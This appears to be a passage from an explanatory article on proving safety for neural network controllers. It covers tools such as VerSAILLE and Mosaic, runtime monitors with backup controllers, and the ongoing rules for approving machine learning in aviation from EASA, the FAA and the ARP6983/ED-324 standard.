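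The condition p > v²/10 works much like a barrier function. The verifier only has to check that the network's output a satisfies the rule for every safe p and v, without following the car through time.

The rule contains squared terms, but most neural network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues developed a second method, Mosaic, which approximates the curved conditions with straight lines and runs an ordinary verifier. If the verifier finds a region that might violate the rule, Mosaic checks it exactly, which is possible because a ReLU network is linear on small enough regions. The method is complete and can list all the regions where the network breaks the rule.

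Teuber and colleagues proved safety for unlimited time in some VerticalCAS scenarios and found unsafe regions in others. In one case, the network advised the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then to descend at the same rate. In another experiment, the researchers discovered only through verification that a controller that performed very well on average was unsafe under unlikely gusts of wind.

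VerSAILLE needs a proven envelope, which may not exist for a new type of plant. The envelope may also be stricter than necessary, so a network that violates it isn't always unsafe. The guarantee also depends on the plant model. If a wet road reduces braking from the modelled 5 m/s² to 3 m/s², a car closing at 20 m/s needs a gap of 67 metres instead of 40.

### Proof in advance or monitoring in operation

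The same rule can protect a system with an unverified network. A runtime monitor checks each action before the system carries it out. If the action breaks the rule, a simple backup controller takes over, in this example by braking fully. Teuber and colleagues derive their rule with an existing method, ModelPlex, which was designed to generate such monitors from a proven envelope.

Monitoring has several advantages over proving safety in advance. The cruise control monitor evaluates one inequality per second, whether the network has 100 neurons or 100 million. It checks the action that the deployed code produces, so rounding inside the network doesn't matter. Engineers can retrain the network without repeating the safety proof. The network can also take camera images as input, as long as other reliable sensors measure the gap and the closing speed.

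A monitor works only if the backup controller is safe in every situation where it might take over. A car can usually brake, but a quadrotor can't simply stop its motors, and its backup controller may be almost as hard to verify as the network. Allowing for sensor errors also makes the monitor intervene earlier. If the radar can overstate the gap by 5 metres, the monitor has to subtract 5 metres from every reading.

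Frequent interventions can be a problem, for instance if the car often brakes hard in traffic. A monitor alone gives no guarantee about how often it will intervene. A proof in advance can establish that the network never breaks the rule in the model, so the backup would be needed only if the real system departs from the model. If the proof fails, Mosaic's list of unsafe regions helps engineers retrain the network or design the backup.

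For a large network with a safe fallback, the monitor is probably the better choice, because current tools may be unable to verify the network at all. For a small controller, computation is rarely a reason to skip the proof. All four tools verified the cruise control benchmark in under four seconds, although building the model and choosing the settings take longer. The proof is most valuable when interventions are disruptive or no simple backup exists. Where an envelope is available, engineers can use it for both the proof and the monitor with little extra work.

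### What aviation authorities accept

Authorities are still deciding how to approve neural networks, and formal proof is only one kind of evidence they might accept. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the approaches of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In aviation, each component has an assurance level based on how serious its failure would be, with A the most critical. EASA initially planned to exclude machine learning from levels A and B, and to accept only networks trained by supervised learning before deployment.

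The FAA decides case by case what evidence to require. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence needed for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D, which is much less critical than controlling the aircraft directly, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

For conventional software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that this measure is almost useless for a neural network, because a single test can exercise every neuron. Formal methods could fill this gap, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe both formal methods and runtime monitors as options that EASA is exploring.

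EASA and Collins Aerospace examined formal methods in a joint project that ended with a report in 2023. They concluded that these methods can help show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. Their demonstration used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground, so it did not involve a closed loop. They also found the tools need to handle larger networks.

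EASA is still preparing its rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that also covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The draft could eventually matter for controllers that learn by trial and error, such as those in the docking and navigation benchmarks.

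In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA asks for verification, robustness testing and monitoring after deployment, but doesn't require formal proof. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first version will cover only levels C and D. In August 2025, the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A supplement on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

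Road vehicles have separate guidance, including ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and artificial intelligence that ISO published in December 2024.

A developer can already submit a reachability proof as supporting evidence for a less critical aviation function, but will probably have to agree with the authority on how much testing the proof can replace. There is no agreed route to approval yet for a neural network that flies an aircraft directly, even with a complete proof. Such a network would probably fall under level A or B.
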